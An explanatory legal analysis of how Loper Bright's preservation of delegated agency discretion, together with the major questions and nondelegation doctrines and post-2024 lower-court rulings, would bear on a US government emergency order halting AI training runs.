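# Loper Bright's exception for delegated discretion, and whether it would support an emergency halt to AI training

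## How US courts review an order issued under a statute

A US federal agency can order a private company to do or stop doing something only if Congress has passed a statute giving it that power. Courts make the final decision on what the statute means. From 1984 to 2024, however, when a statute was ambiguous, courts had to accept any reasonable interpretation from the agency that administers it. This rule was called Chevron deference, after the case that established it. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

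Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote for the majority, acknowledged that Congress may still leave a choice to an agency, for example by using the word "appropriate". The scope of that exception affects whether the government could halt the training of an AI model in an emergency. (Training is the long computation in which a developer builds a model from data.) The government would have to act quickly, so it would need to rely on existing statutes. Congress wrote many of the statutes it might use decades ago, in broad language, for wars, shortages and foreign threats.

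### Two questions for every order

Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) that agencies "have only those powers given to them by Congress." An agency that sees a danger no statute covers can ask Congress for a new statute, but it cannot act on the danger alone. The President has some powers directly from the Constitution, but they do not easily extend to private business. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, his lawyers did not claim that any statute authorized the seizure, and the Court held it unlawful.

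When a company challenges an agency order issued under a statute, the court decides whether the statute authorizes it and, if so, whether the agency used that authority reasonably.

Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them, sets a different standard for each question. The court must "decide all relevant questions of law", so it answers the first question itself. On the second, it asks whether the agency's choice was "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion", which in practice means whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained what it did. A judge must let a reasoned choice stand even if they would have chosen differently.

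The facts of *Loper Bright* show the difference. Federal fisheries law lets the government require fishing boats to carry observers, who collect data on the catch. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service approved a rule that could require owners of Atlantic herring boats to hire the observers themselves, at up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. Congress had named three groups that must cover such costs, and had capped the fees for two of them at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch. It had written no such provision for Atlantic herring. Whether the Service could make the herring owners pay anyway depends on how far the statute reaches. The Service also aimed to cover 50 percent of trips, and picking that figure instead of 30 or 70 is a choice within the statute. Owners who lost on the statute's reach could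 still challenge the 50 percent target, but they would be much less likely to win.

### What Chevron gave agencies

Chevron governed the first question, and it had two steps. At step one, the judge asked whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it had, the judge applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, at step two the judge had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

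In the original case, the Clean Air Act applied to each "stationary source" of pollution, and the dispute was over whether a "source" was a single smokestack or the whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed states to treat all the polluting devices in one industrial grouping as though a single bubble enclosed them. The Court found that Congress had not addressed the point in enough detail and that EPA's answer was permissible, so it accepted that answer, even though EPA had changed its position from time to time.

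The justices later explained that the rule rests on a presumption that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute an agency carries out, it wants the agency to resolve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) adds two assumptions behind the rule, that agencies know more than judges about the statutes they carry out and that they answer to voters through the President.

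By 2024 the Court had narrowed Chevron considerably. It had largely confined the rule to formal hearings and to regulations made after public notice and comment, and had refused to apply it to questions of deep economic and political significance. The Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, although the Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts relied on it until it was overruled.

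Because of these limits, an agency's emergency order halting AI training, written in a few days without public comment, would probably not have received Chevron deference even when the doctrine was strongest. The end of Chevron therefore weakens the legal defense of such an order less than that of an ordinary regulation.

### Loper Bright's holding, and the weight an agency keeps

The herring fishing companies lost in both appeals courts. The D.C. Circuit found that the statute was not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the Service under Chevron. Judge Walker dissented. He reasoned that Congress had provided for industry-paid observers in some other fisheries but not for herring, so the agency could not require them here. The Supreme Court considered only whether to keep Chevron, and six justices voted to overrule it.

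Roberts argued first from the text of section 706, which tells courts to decide *all* relevant questions of law. The section sets a deferential standard for reviewing agencies' policy choices and findings of fact, but none for questions of law. He then argued against the presumption that Congress, by leaving a statute ambiguous, meant to let the agency interpret it. Many ambiguities, perhaps most, are accidental, so they are poor evidence of that intent. Judges regularly interpret ambiguous statutes in cases that involve no agency, and they keep working until they find the best reading. Roberts saw no reason to stop sooner because an agency is a party, since "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." Courts must use their independent judgment and may not defer to an agency "simply because a statute is ambiguous".

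Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress's instructions sometimes leave a gap, which an agency is better placed than a court to fill. Roberts answered that nobody can say where the gap begins, because one judge sees ambiguity everywhere and another almost never does. That is a fair objection to a rule that depends on ambiguity, but a weaker one to the idea that some statutes leave a choice open. Roberts accepted that idea when he allowed for discretion that Congress has delegated, and any argument for an AI halt would have to start from that allowance.

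The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding who pays for herring observers. It also left standing the earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under Chevron, including the one on the bubble. An agency can therefore still rely on a past ruling in its favor on the same point of the same statute.

An agency's opinion about its own statute also keeps some weight. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Court called such opinions a body of experience to which judges may turn for guidance. An opinion has "power to persuade, if lacking power to control", and its weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is and how consistent it is with the agency's earlier and later views. Roberts added that a reading counts for more if the agency adopted it around the time of enactment and stuck to it, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

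An AI halt would do badly on most of that list, because the agency would be reading an old statute in a new way. Roberts's own example is discouraging because it comes from an emergency. In 1944 the Court refused to follow the wartime Price Administrator on whether a certain warehouse was a "public utility" exempt from his price controls, partly because his view had "hardly seasoned" into settled practice. The agency would be most persuasive on technical questions, such as what a given model can do and how sure its testers are.

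In the early 1940s the Court sometimes went beyond respectful consideration and deferred to an agency that had applied a broad statutory term to facts it had found, as when the National Labor Relations Board decided that newsboys were "employees". Roberts did not reject those cases, but he read them as limited to "factbound determinations" and pointed out that the Court had followed them unevenly even then. Whether a particular training run meets a statutory description looks more like the newsboy question than the bubble question in *Chevron*, so a government lawyer would certainly cite the older cases, but it seems unwise to count on them.

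### The major questions doctrine

Under the separate major questions doctrine, the executive needs "clear congressional authorization" for a power of vast economic or political significance, and a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. The leading case is *West Virginia*. Since 1970 the Clean Air Act had let EPA set limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", which EPA had always taken to mean measures a plant could use to run more cleanly. In its 2015 Clean Power Plan, EPA interpreted "system" to include shifting electricity generation nationwide away from coal, reducing coal's share from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. Roberts held that this was a major question because EPA had found a new power in an old and rarely used provision, the power would let it restructure a national industry, and Congress had repeatedly declined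 to enact such a program itself. The plan therefore needed clear authorization, and the word "system" was far too vague to provide it.

After *Loper Bright*, a judge starts out favoring neither the agency nor the company and looks for the best reading of the statute. In a major questions case, the judge starts out doubting the agency, which may lose even if its reading is the best one, unless that reading is also clear. An agency that used a statute from the 1950s to stop AI training would be open to the same description Roberts gave of EPA.

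### When the President signs the order

Many emergency statutes grant their powers expressly to the President. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the APA does not bind him. In the census, the Commerce Department had assigned 922,819 military personnel overseas to their home states, which moved one seat in the House of Representatives from Massachusetts to Washington State. A lower court found the method arbitrary and capricious. The Supreme Court reversed because the step with legal effect was the President's report to Congress, and the President is not an "agency" under the APA. The Act does not mention the President, and given his constitutional position, the Court would not read that silence as subjecting him to it.

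The Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) took this further. Workers' unions, politicians and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that the commission that put it on the closure list had held closed meetings and used improper criteria. But the President had approved the list, and the statute let him approve or reject it "for whatever reason he sees fit". The Court held that judges do not review how the President uses discretion that Congress has given him in that way. They can still hear a claim that he violated the Constitution, and the Court assumed, without deciding, that they can hear some claims that he broke a statute. Lawyers call the review that remains outside the APA ultra vires review. It is narrow, and courts ask whether the official plainly exceeded the power that the statute gives.

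Review of an order halting AI training therefore depends heavily on whether an agency or the President issues it. An agency must show both that the statute authorizes its order and that the order is not arbitrary and capricious. A President largely avoids the second requirement, because arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from the APA. Courts can still decide whether the statute authorizes a President's order, as they did in the 2026 ruling on the President's emergency tariffs, but they do so outside section 706, the provision on which *Loper Bright* rests. Kathryn Kovacs (2020), in *Constraining the Statutory President*, objects to this arrangement because agencies must give notice, take comments and explain themselves, while a President who uses a purely statutory power need do none of these things.

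The gap is smaller in practice. *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, an entry in an open law casebook on H2O, points out that a President must almost always rely on agencies to carry out a decision, and the APA does bind agencies. A developer could therefore sue the department that enforces the halt. It is harder to say how much the department would share the President's freedom from the APA, because that depends on whether the statute leaves the department any decision of its own.

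### Two imagined orders

All this is easier to apply to a definite order than to "a halt" in general. Take two, both imagined:

- **The broad order:** for 90 days, no US developer may carry out a training run above 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion of them.
- **The narrow order:** one named developer must stop one named training run for 30 days.

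This report considers two orders because the answer may depend on an order's size. In *West Virginia*, Roberts looked to the "history and the breadth" of the power that an agency claims, along with its economic and political significance. The broad order covers a whole industry's largest projects, while the narrow one affects a single company for a month. The major questions doctrine might begin to apply somewhere between them, but the Court has not said where. *West Virginia v. EPA Some Answers about Major Questions*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, criticizes Roberts for giving lower courts little guidance on when a question is major. The agency would also have to justify the two orders differently. It could defend the narrow order with evidence about one model and one company's precautions, but for the broad order it would need a reason to stop every run above a threshold, including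 runs that nobody has found dangerous.

The doctrine could still apply to the narrow order, because Roberts asked about the authority an agency asserts, which can be much larger than the order before the court. EPA's lawyers assured the justices that the agency would never demand a ruinously expensive shift away from coal, and the Court took that assurance as a sign of how much EPA was claiming the right to decide. A developer told to stop one run would similarly argue that if the statute allows this order, it allows the government to stop any training run by sending a separate letter for each.

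## The passage in Loper Bright that preserves agency discretion

A government lawyer defending either order would be safer arguing that Congress left the choice to the agency, and that the agency has made it, than arguing over the best reading of an ambiguous word. Two paragraphs of Roberts's opinion in *Loper Bright*, the delegation passage, leave room for the safer argument.

In the first paragraph of the passage, Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that a statute's meaning "may well be" that the agency has "a degree of discretion", and that Congress has often enacted such statutes. Some expressly give an agency the authority to define a particular term. Some let it make rules to "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme. Others let it regulate within the limits of a flexible word, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In the second paragraph, he wrote that a court that finds such a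 delegation must confirm that it is constitutional, fix its boundaries, and ensure that the agency engaged in "reasoned decisionmaking" within them.

The passage applies only when delegation is the "best reading" of the statute. Ambiguity no longer counts as a delegation, so the agency has to point to one in the statute's words, and the judge decides without deference whether it is there. Shortly before the passage, Chief Justice Roberts cited Louis Jaffe, a scholar who had worked in several agencies during the New Deal, for the view that the court decides "as a 'question of law' whether there is 'discretion'". A developer fighting a halt would therefore get an independent ruling on whether the agency has that discretion. The agency's judgment about AI risk would carry real weight only if the developer lost on that point.

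### Statutes that name who defines a term

In an express delegation, the easiest kind to recognize, the statute names the official who is to define a term or make a judgment. Roberts took his description of it from *Batterton v. Francis* (1977), a Supreme Court case about welfare payments.

In 1961 Congress extended a federal welfare program, as an experiment, to some children who were poor because a parent was out of work. It let each state define "unemployment". When Congress made the extension permanent in 1968, it took back some of that power by requiring that a father's unemployment be "determined in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary" of Health, Education, and Welfare.

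Maryland refused to pay if the father had lost his work in a way that disqualified him from state unemployment insurance. Families sued, some in which the father had been fired for missing too much work and others in which he was on strike. A federal court ruled for them, finding that Maryland's rule conflicted with the Secretary's regulation. The Secretary then amended the regulation to let states exclude strikers and men who had lost their jobs through their own conduct, though it still generally counted a father as unemployed if he worked less than 100 hours a month. The lower courts struck down the amended regulation, partly because a man who has been fired is unemployed in the ordinary sense of the word.

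That reading of the word is hard to fault, but the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Blackmun wrote that the issue was "not how the statutory term should be interpreted" but whether the Secretary's regulation was proper. Congress had given the Secretary the main responsibility for interpreting "unemployment", so a court could reject his regulation only if he had exceeded his authority or acted arbitrarily, not simply because it would have read the word differently. The Court found that he had done neither, because he had adopted a widely used standard from state unemployment insurance and the exclusion suited a program meant for people who were out of work involuntarily.

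Blackmun contrasted this with a 1946 case about the word "wages" in another part of the same Act. Congress had not asked the Social Security Board to define that word. The Board decided that back pay did not count as wages, and the Court rejected that decision, adding that an agency "may not finally decide the limits of its statutory power." Both "wages" and "unemployment" were familiar words in the Act, but the Secretary won where the Board had lost because Congress had added ten words in parentheses after "unemployment" that left its definition to him.

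Roberts gave two further examples in footnote 5. Federal wage law exempts some workers who provide "companionship services" to the old and infirm, as the Secretary of Labor defines those terms. A nuclear safety statute requires notice to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that "could create a substantial safety hazard", as the Commission's regulations define it. The nuclear example comes closest to AI because it leaves a technical judgment about danger to a specialist agency. But the Commission's definition only determines which defects companies must report, so even a broad one would not let the agency shut anything down. To halt AI training, the government would need a statute that both lets an official decide what counts as a danger and authorizes the government to stop private activity once the official has decided.

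### Statutes that leave the details

The phrase "fill up the details" comes from *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), which predates most federal agencies. In that case, Congress had delegated the power to the federal courts.

The dispute was over how to collect a debt in Kentucky. Under state law, a debtor could put off payment for two years by giving a bond, unless the creditor agreed to accept notes of the Bank of the Commonwealth of Kentucky. A federal marshal took such a bond from a debtor who had lost in federal court. The creditors objected, and the judges below, who disagreed with one another, sent the questions to the Supreme Court. According to Ballotpedia's *Wayman v. Southard*, Chief Justice John Marshall held that state statutes could not bind the federal courts. Congress had let those courts alter their own procedures for enforcing judgments as they thought expedient, so Marshall had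 to decide whether Congress could delegate that power.

Marshall held that it could. In the extract reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 1*, a collection of documents on the Constitution, he distinguished "important subjects", which Congress must regulate entirely itself, from lesser ones. On those, Congress may make a general provision and let others complete it. He admitted that nobody had drawn the exact line between the two.

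A detail could still matter a great deal to the person it affected. A companion case concerned another statute, which let federal courts regulate their practice as "fit and necessary for the advancement of justice". According to the extract in the University of Chicago Press collection, the Court held that a federal court in Kentucky could extend its debt-collection process from personal property to land, so a debtor could lose a farm because of what the Court regarded as a matter of procedure.

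This part of the delegation passage offers little help to a government that wants to halt AI training. An agency can fill in details only if Congress has already made the general provision. If a statute regulated training runs and left the testing schedule to an agency, a 30-day pause while testers finished their work might count as a detail. Under a statute about wartime supplies or foreign threats, whether to stop training at all looks much more like one of Marshall's important subjects.

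### Statutes with flexible words

Emergency statutes more often use broad words to describe what an official may do. For such words, Roberts cited the Supreme Court's *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which concerned mercury and other hazardous pollutants from power plants.

In 1990 Congress set up a program to control more than 180 hazardous air pollutants. EPA had to regulate any source that emitted more than 10 tons a year of a single pollutant or more than 25 tons a year of several combined. But other parts of the same law were expected to reduce power plants' emissions anyway, so Congress told EPA to study the health hazards that would remain and to regulate the plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary after considering the results of the study".

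Those words left EPA to judge how much remaining risk was too much and whether the available controls were good enough to justify acting. EPA finished the study in 1998, concluded in 2000 that regulation was appropriate and necessary, and confirmed that finding in 2012. It considered regulation appropriate because the emissions endangered health and the environment and because controls existed, and necessary because the law's other requirements had not removed the danger.

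Roberts cited this provision in footnote 6, along with one from the Clean Water Act that applies whenever, "in the judgment of" EPA's Administrator, discharges would interfere with the water quality needed to protect public health and other interests. The part he quoted from the Clean Water Act contains neither "appropriate" nor "reasonable." This example helps the government because it suggests that a statute can leave flexibility by making a power depend on an official's judgment, as emergency statutes commonly do.

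In both examples, however, the surrounding provisions are narrow. Hickman and Wildermuth, in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (2025), point out that the water provision applies where ordinary limits have failed to protect a specific portion of a waterway, and that EPA must give notice and hold a public hearing before it sets stricter limits. Congress had identified the problem and the remedy, and left EPA to decide when the problem warranted the remedy. A statute that lets an official take "appropriate" measures against any kind of threat gives the official far more discretion, and footnote 6 contains no such example.

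### Why EPA lost

EPA had the flexible wording and still lost, by five votes to four, because it had decided that costs "should not be considered" in making its finding. It had estimated the costs, in an analysis that it published with the regulation:

| EPA's estimate | Per year |
|---|---|
| Cost to power plants | $9.6 billion |
| Benefits of reducing hazardous pollutants, so far as EPA could quantify them | $4 million to $6 million |
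| Total quantified benefits, including side effects such as less particulate pollution | $37 billion to $90 billion |

In the first two rows, the costs were between 1,600 and 2,400 times the benefits. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that "appropriate" leaves an agency flexibility. But he held that the word naturally includes all the relevant factors, and that an agency cannot call a regulation appropriate if it refused to consider a factor as important as cost. Congress had also ordered two other studies in the same part of the Act, one of which reflected a concern with cost. EPA argued that it could consider costs later, when it set the limits. Scalia answered that costs were still relevant to the decision whether to regulate at all.

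The side benefits in the third row of the table far exceed the cost, but they could not save the regulation, because a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds that the agency gave when it acted. EPA had not based its finding on those benefits, and it conceded that the whole analysis had "played no role".

This failure could fall under two of Roberts's three tasks. It can be described as a misreading of "appropriate", which would put EPA's mistake outside the boundaries of the delegation, or as bad reasoning on a question EPA was free to decide, because it ignored a relevant factor. Scalia's opinion supports both descriptions. The distinction hardly mattered in 2015, because Chevron still applied and the Court found EPA's position unreasonable even with deference. Now an agency gets no deference on where the boundaries lie, so a challenger has a strong incentive to present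 a complaint about a missing factor as a dispute over what the statute means.

An agency that halted training under a statute with a similar word would have to consider the cost of the halt and state its conclusion in the order itself. The Court left EPA to decide, within reasonable limits, how to account for cost, so a short, honest assessment might be enough in an emergency. The narrow order would be easier to defend, because the agency could compare one developer's loss from a 30-day delay with evidence about one model. To defend the broad order, the agency would also have to explain why developers whose runs had raised no concern should bear the cost of stopping.

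### How open a delegation may be

Roberts told courts to uphold only "constitutional delegations". He was referring to the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its power to make law. The test is lenient. Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses the power, and the Court has found that a statute failed this test in only two cases, both in 1935. In one of them, Congress had let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas without saying when he should do so.

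Three members of the current Court favor a stricter test. Justice Gorsuch proposed one in his 2019 dissent in *Gundy v. United States*. As Hickman and Wildermuth describe it, he would ask whether Congress had made the policy decisions itself and left only details to others. This test would turn Marshall's loose distinction from 1825 into a constitutional rule.

The Court declined to take that approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter. The challengers called this an unlimited power to tax because Congress had set no cap on the sum, and a federal appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress had described whom the fund should serve and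 what kinds of service it should support, and had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for that purpose. She read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC could not collect more than the program needed. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito.

An ordinary word can supply the necessary limit if the rest of the statute makes clear what it requires. "Sufficient" works because the reader can tell from the statute what it must be sufficient for. An emergency statute that let an official do whatever seemed appropriate, without stating a purpose or describing the threat, would be more likely to be struck down, though few statutes are that vague. Kagan also repeated that Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical one, so a vague statute would be harder to defend if it were used for the broad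 order than for the narrow order. But Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that the doctrine has had even less force in national security and foreign policy, and the government would probably put an AI emergency in one of those categories.

If the government used an emergency statute to halt AI training, a court would therefore be more likely to read the statute narrowly, to avoid the constitutional problem, than to strike it down. Hickman and Wildermuth note that some scholars, and Gorsuch himself, see the major questions doctrine as serving the same purpose. Claiming broader authority under the statute would thus give the court more reason to read it narrowly.

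### Whether Chevron survives under another name

Commentators disagreed about the size of the exception from the start. In *Chevron By Any Other Name*, a short essay published on the day of the decision, Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argued that "many, most or even all" of the old Chevron cases could now be relabeled as cases of delegation. Cary Coglianese and David Froomkin later called the new framework "just the Chevron framework redescribed". Other early commentators instead expected the decision to cripple regulation.

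The argument for relabeling is serious, because a judge who would once have called a statute ambiguous can now find that its best reading leaves the matter to the agency, and then ask whether the agency acted reasonably. The result could easily be the same. Roberts in effect answered that finding an ambiguity is different from finding a delegation. He quoted the scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that an ambiguity "is simply not a delegation of law-interpreting power." Roberts added that before 1984, courts had looked for delegations one statute at a time.

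Hickman and Wildermuth take a middle position and try to define the difference precisely. They argue that courts applying *Chevron* focused on the unclear term, such as "stationary source", and that any ambiguity was enough for deference as long as the statute somewhere gave the agency power to make rules. They think courts should now look at the words that grant that power. If Congress named the subject for the rules, the agency has discretion, and a court should ask only whether it stayed within bounds and reasoned properly. One report by New York tax lawyers counted 550 such grants in the federal tax code. But if Congress only gave the agency a general power to make the rules it finds necessary to carry out the statute, the court should interpret the statute independently and give the agency's view whatever weight it merits under *Skidmore*. This approach would take real power away from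 agencies, because the Supreme Court had treated the two kinds of grant alike under *Chevron* as recently as 2011.

This reading fits Roberts's footnotes well, since all four statutes he cited there name a particular subject, but it fits the phrase "fill up the details" less well. Hickman and Wildermuth take the phrase to mean the details of a specific scheme, but Roberts wrote only of "a statutory scheme", and a general power to make rules for carrying out a statute sounds very much like a power to fill up its details. He gave no modern example that would settle the question. Hickman and Wildermuth acknowledge that he did not use their categories and that his explanation was short and somewhat unclear. Lower courts have had to work out what he meant case by case, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024).

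If courts adopt this sorting, many emergency statutes will be hard to classify. They resemble specific grants because Congress usually names the official and the kind of threat, but they also resemble general grants because Congress leaves the activity to be regulated almost entirely open. Under such a statute, the official would have chosen AI training as the activity to regulate. The government's case would be stronger if the statute at least named computing, communications or another activity that plainly includes training.

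The passage also may not cover emergency orders. Hickman and Wildermuth observe that every example Roberts gave involved rulemaking, and they leave other kinds of agency decision for later work. The broad order resembles a rule, though one issued without the usual notice and comment, while the narrow order is a command to a single company. But Roberts's reasoning does not limit discretion to rulemaking, since Congress can leave an official a choice about one company as easily as about an industry. If courts read the passage that way, a hurried order could fare better under it than under Chevron, which probably would not have covered such an order.

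## How courts since 2024 have read "appropriate" and "necessary"

Lower federal courts began applying the delegation passage within three months of *Loper Bright*. They have had little trouble with statutes that authorize an official to define a term. They disagree about broad words such as "necessary", which are common in emergency statutes. A regional appeals court's ruling binds only the courts in its region, so conflicting readings can both stand until the Supreme Court chooses between them.

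### A power to "define and delimit"

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had a fairly easy statute to apply in September 2024. Federal law requires overtime pay for work beyond 40 hours a week, but it exempts employees who work in a "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity". The law lets the Secretary of Labor define and delimit those terms. Since 1938 the Labor Department has used that power to set a minimum salary for the exemption, and an employee who earns less does not qualify, whatever their duties. In 2019 the Department raised the minimum from $455 a week to $684.

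Robert Mayfield, who runs thirteen fast-food restaurants in Austin, sued. He challenged the use of any salary test, not the figure itself, because Congress had described the exempt jobs by their duties. Judge Elrod (2024), in *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor*, ruled against him. Nobody disputed that Congress had expressly delegated the definition, so the only question was how far the delegation reached. She reasoned that a definition can combine different kinds of characteristics, as "bachelor" combines sex and marital status, and that "executive" suggests a rank for which salary is a reasonable proxy. Mayfield pointed out that Congress had written a salary test into other exemptions, including one for baseball players. Elrod replied that Congress may have chosen not to require one here and still have left the Secretary free to add it.

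She also said that a characteristic with no rational relationship to the statute would raise serious questions, and so would a proxy that often gave different results from the characteristic Congress chose, because the agency would then be replacing the statute's terms. The broad order uses the size of a training run as a proxy for danger. If a statute let an official define which computing activities are dangerous, the official would have to show that runs above 10^26 operations and dangerous runs are mostly the same runs. If many of the large runs were harmless, developers could argue that the official had replaced the statute's test of danger with a test of size.

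Elrod considered the major questions doctrine before she turned to the delegation, which suggests that even express words do not exempt an agency from it. She listed three triggers and treated any one of them as enough:

- great political significance
- regulation of a significant part of the economy, or a requirement that private parties spend billions of dollars
- intrusion into an area that belongs to state law

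She took this list from Justice Gorsuch's concurrence in *West Virginia*, not the majority opinion, as a post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, points out.

The salary rule met none of the three criteria. Its first-year economic effect was about $472 million, while the Supreme Court's recent cases had involved hundreds of billions. It took 1.2 million workers out of the exemption, a small share of the workforce. The Department had claimed the same power continuously for more than eighty years.

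Mayfield wanted the court to consider the largest rule that the Department's theory would allow. Elrod looked at the rule the Department had issued, because she thought the Supreme Court's more recent cases did the same. Her approach would help the narrow order considerably, since delaying one training run by 30 days would probably cost far less than the sums in those cases. But it is hard to reconcile with the part of *West Virginia* in which Roberts counted the breadth of EPA's claim against the agency, and another court might not follow her. An agency halting AI training would also have no eighty-year record to cite. The Fifth Circuit had already applied the doctrine to the storage of nuclear waste because of that issue's political significance. If one trigger is enough, political controversy alone could bring even the narrow order under the doctrine.

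### Broad words without a judge of them

In December 2024, the Sixth Circuit took up a harder kind of statute, one that lets the Attorney General cancel the removal of a person who entered the country illegally if, among other conditions, removal would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to a close relative who is a citizen or permanent resident. Miguel Angel Moctezuma-Reyes, a Mexican citizen who had entered illegally in 2005, relied on the hardship to his two younger sons, American citizens aged 14 and 7. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which exercises the Attorney General's power, found that hardship insufficient, and the government asked the court to defer to the Board's reading of the phrase.

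In *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland*, Judge Thapar (2024) refused to read the statutory phrase at issue as a delegation of discretion. He accepted that it somewhat resembles "appropriate" or "reasonable", but the statutes that Roberts cited as examples of flexible language also contain a word that assigns the judgment to someone. In the provisions on power plants and water pollution, those words are "finds" and "judgment". Thapar held that courts should defer only if Congress included words such as "judgment", "opinion" or "finds". If broad language were enough by itself, he wrote, courts would drift back into treating imprecise words as implicit delegations, which would restore the *Chevron* doctrine that *Loper Bright* overruled.

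Thapar also had good evidence about this statute. Another provision of the same law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security act if he is of "the opinion" that certain people would suffer extreme hardship. An older version of the provision before the court applied where "in the opinion of the Attorney General" deportation would cause the hardship. Congress later dropped those words, and a judge applying a much looser test could have reached the same result from that change alone. An emergency statute that has always used "necessary" without such words would be a better test of Thapar's rule.

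The government still won. Thapar read the phrase to mean hardship significantly different from or greater than what a deported person's family normally suffers, which is almost exactly how the Board had read it in 2001, and he held that the two boys' hardship did not meet that standard. Judge Stranch agreed with the result but not the method. She objected that the Sixth Circuit had already applied the Board's test many times, and that neither side had raised or briefed the question of the Board's discretion. The lack of briefing is a reason for some caution about the strict rule the court adopted.

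The statute says that the Attorney General "may" cancel a removal, so he can refuse even someone who is eligible. Thapar held that "may" gives him no discretion over whether the person is eligible. By the same reasoning, if an emergency statute says that the President "may" act when some condition exists, he can decline to act, but a court can still decide for itself whether the condition exists.

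The Board lost the same argument in a Tenth Circuit case about who counts as a "child". According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Tenth Circuit Applies Loper Bright*, the court rejected the claim that Congress had given the Board latitude to interpret the term, and interpreted the statute without deference.

### The herring rule upheld again

The Supreme Court sent the herring cases back, and the Rhode Island case, *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, returned to Judge William Smith. He had upheld the monitoring rule in 2021 by deferring to the agency under Chevron. On July 15, 2025, he upheld it again, this time saying he had used his independent judgment.

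Smith started with the provision that lets a fishery plan require boats to carry observers. The owners accepted that the government could put monitors on their boats and objected only to paying for them. Smith answered that, under the "default norm", the government does not reimburse businesses for the cost of complying with valid regulations. The phrase came from the First Circuit's 2023 decision in the same case, which had taken it from a judge's concurrence in an earlier case.

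His second ground was the delegation passage. Besides the measures the fisheries statute lists, a plan may impose other measures and restrictions "as are determined to be necessary and appropriate" for conserving and managing the fishery. Smith held that this gives the National Marine Fisheries Service a large degree of discretion "in no uncertain terms". He found further support in a provision that lets the Service penalize an owner who fails to make "any payment required for observer services", which would make little sense if Congress had not expected owners to pay for observers. The owners replied that the penalty was meant for foreign vessels, for which Congress had expressly provided industry funding, but Smith found no such limit in the provision's wording.

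It is hard to tell how much the result depends on the discretion. The default norm and the penalty provision might have been enough on their own, so the First Circuit could uphold the rule without addressing "necessary and appropriate". But Smith also used that phrase to answer the owners' argument that Congress had provided for industry funding elsewhere but not here. In his view, a broad residual power covers what the specific provisions omit. The government would need the same argument to stop AI training under a general clause in an emergency statute whose specific clauses do not mention training.

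Opponents of the ruling say Smith skipped a task that *Loper Bright* gives to judges. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rhode Island Judge Rules Against Fishermen in Companion Case to Loper Bright* says he did not address the boundaries of the discretion he had found. Shapiro and Burrus (2026), in *Amicus Brief*, object that he deferred to an interpretation from before the end of Chevron. Smith did name a boundary, the ten national standards that every fishery plan must meet, and he relied on earlier rulings that the monitoring rule stayed within it. The pages he cited from those rulings dealt with the owners' other claims, not with Chevron. The complaint about boundaries still has some force, because meeting every standard for managing fish does not settle whether the power to impose "measures" includes the power to make someone else pay for them.

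The owners appealed. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represents them, argued in its opening brief of January 16, 2026, that the default norm does not exist. Its *NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Rule Requiring Fishermen to Pay* (2026) adds that these boats freeze their catch at sea and usually stay out for 7 to 14 days, compared with 2 or 3 for others in the fishery. At $710 a day, a monitor on a 14-day trip would cost $9,940. A week later, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) argued in a brief that industry funding is not a "necessary and appropriate" measure at all. The appeal was still pending before the First Circuit in mid-August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026).

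### The strict test and the generous test

Thapar's opinion is the leading statement of the strict test. Matthew Stephenson, a Harvard law professor, offers its best-known academic rival in *The Gray Area* (2026). He argues that courts should return to the approach of two 1940s cases, *Gray v. Powell* and the newsboy case, *NLRB v. Hearst Publications*. On his reading, if a statute tells an agency to take some binding action, such as issuing a permit or imposing an obligation, and the agency must apply an imprecise term to do so, courts should presume that Congress left the agency to decide the term's limits.

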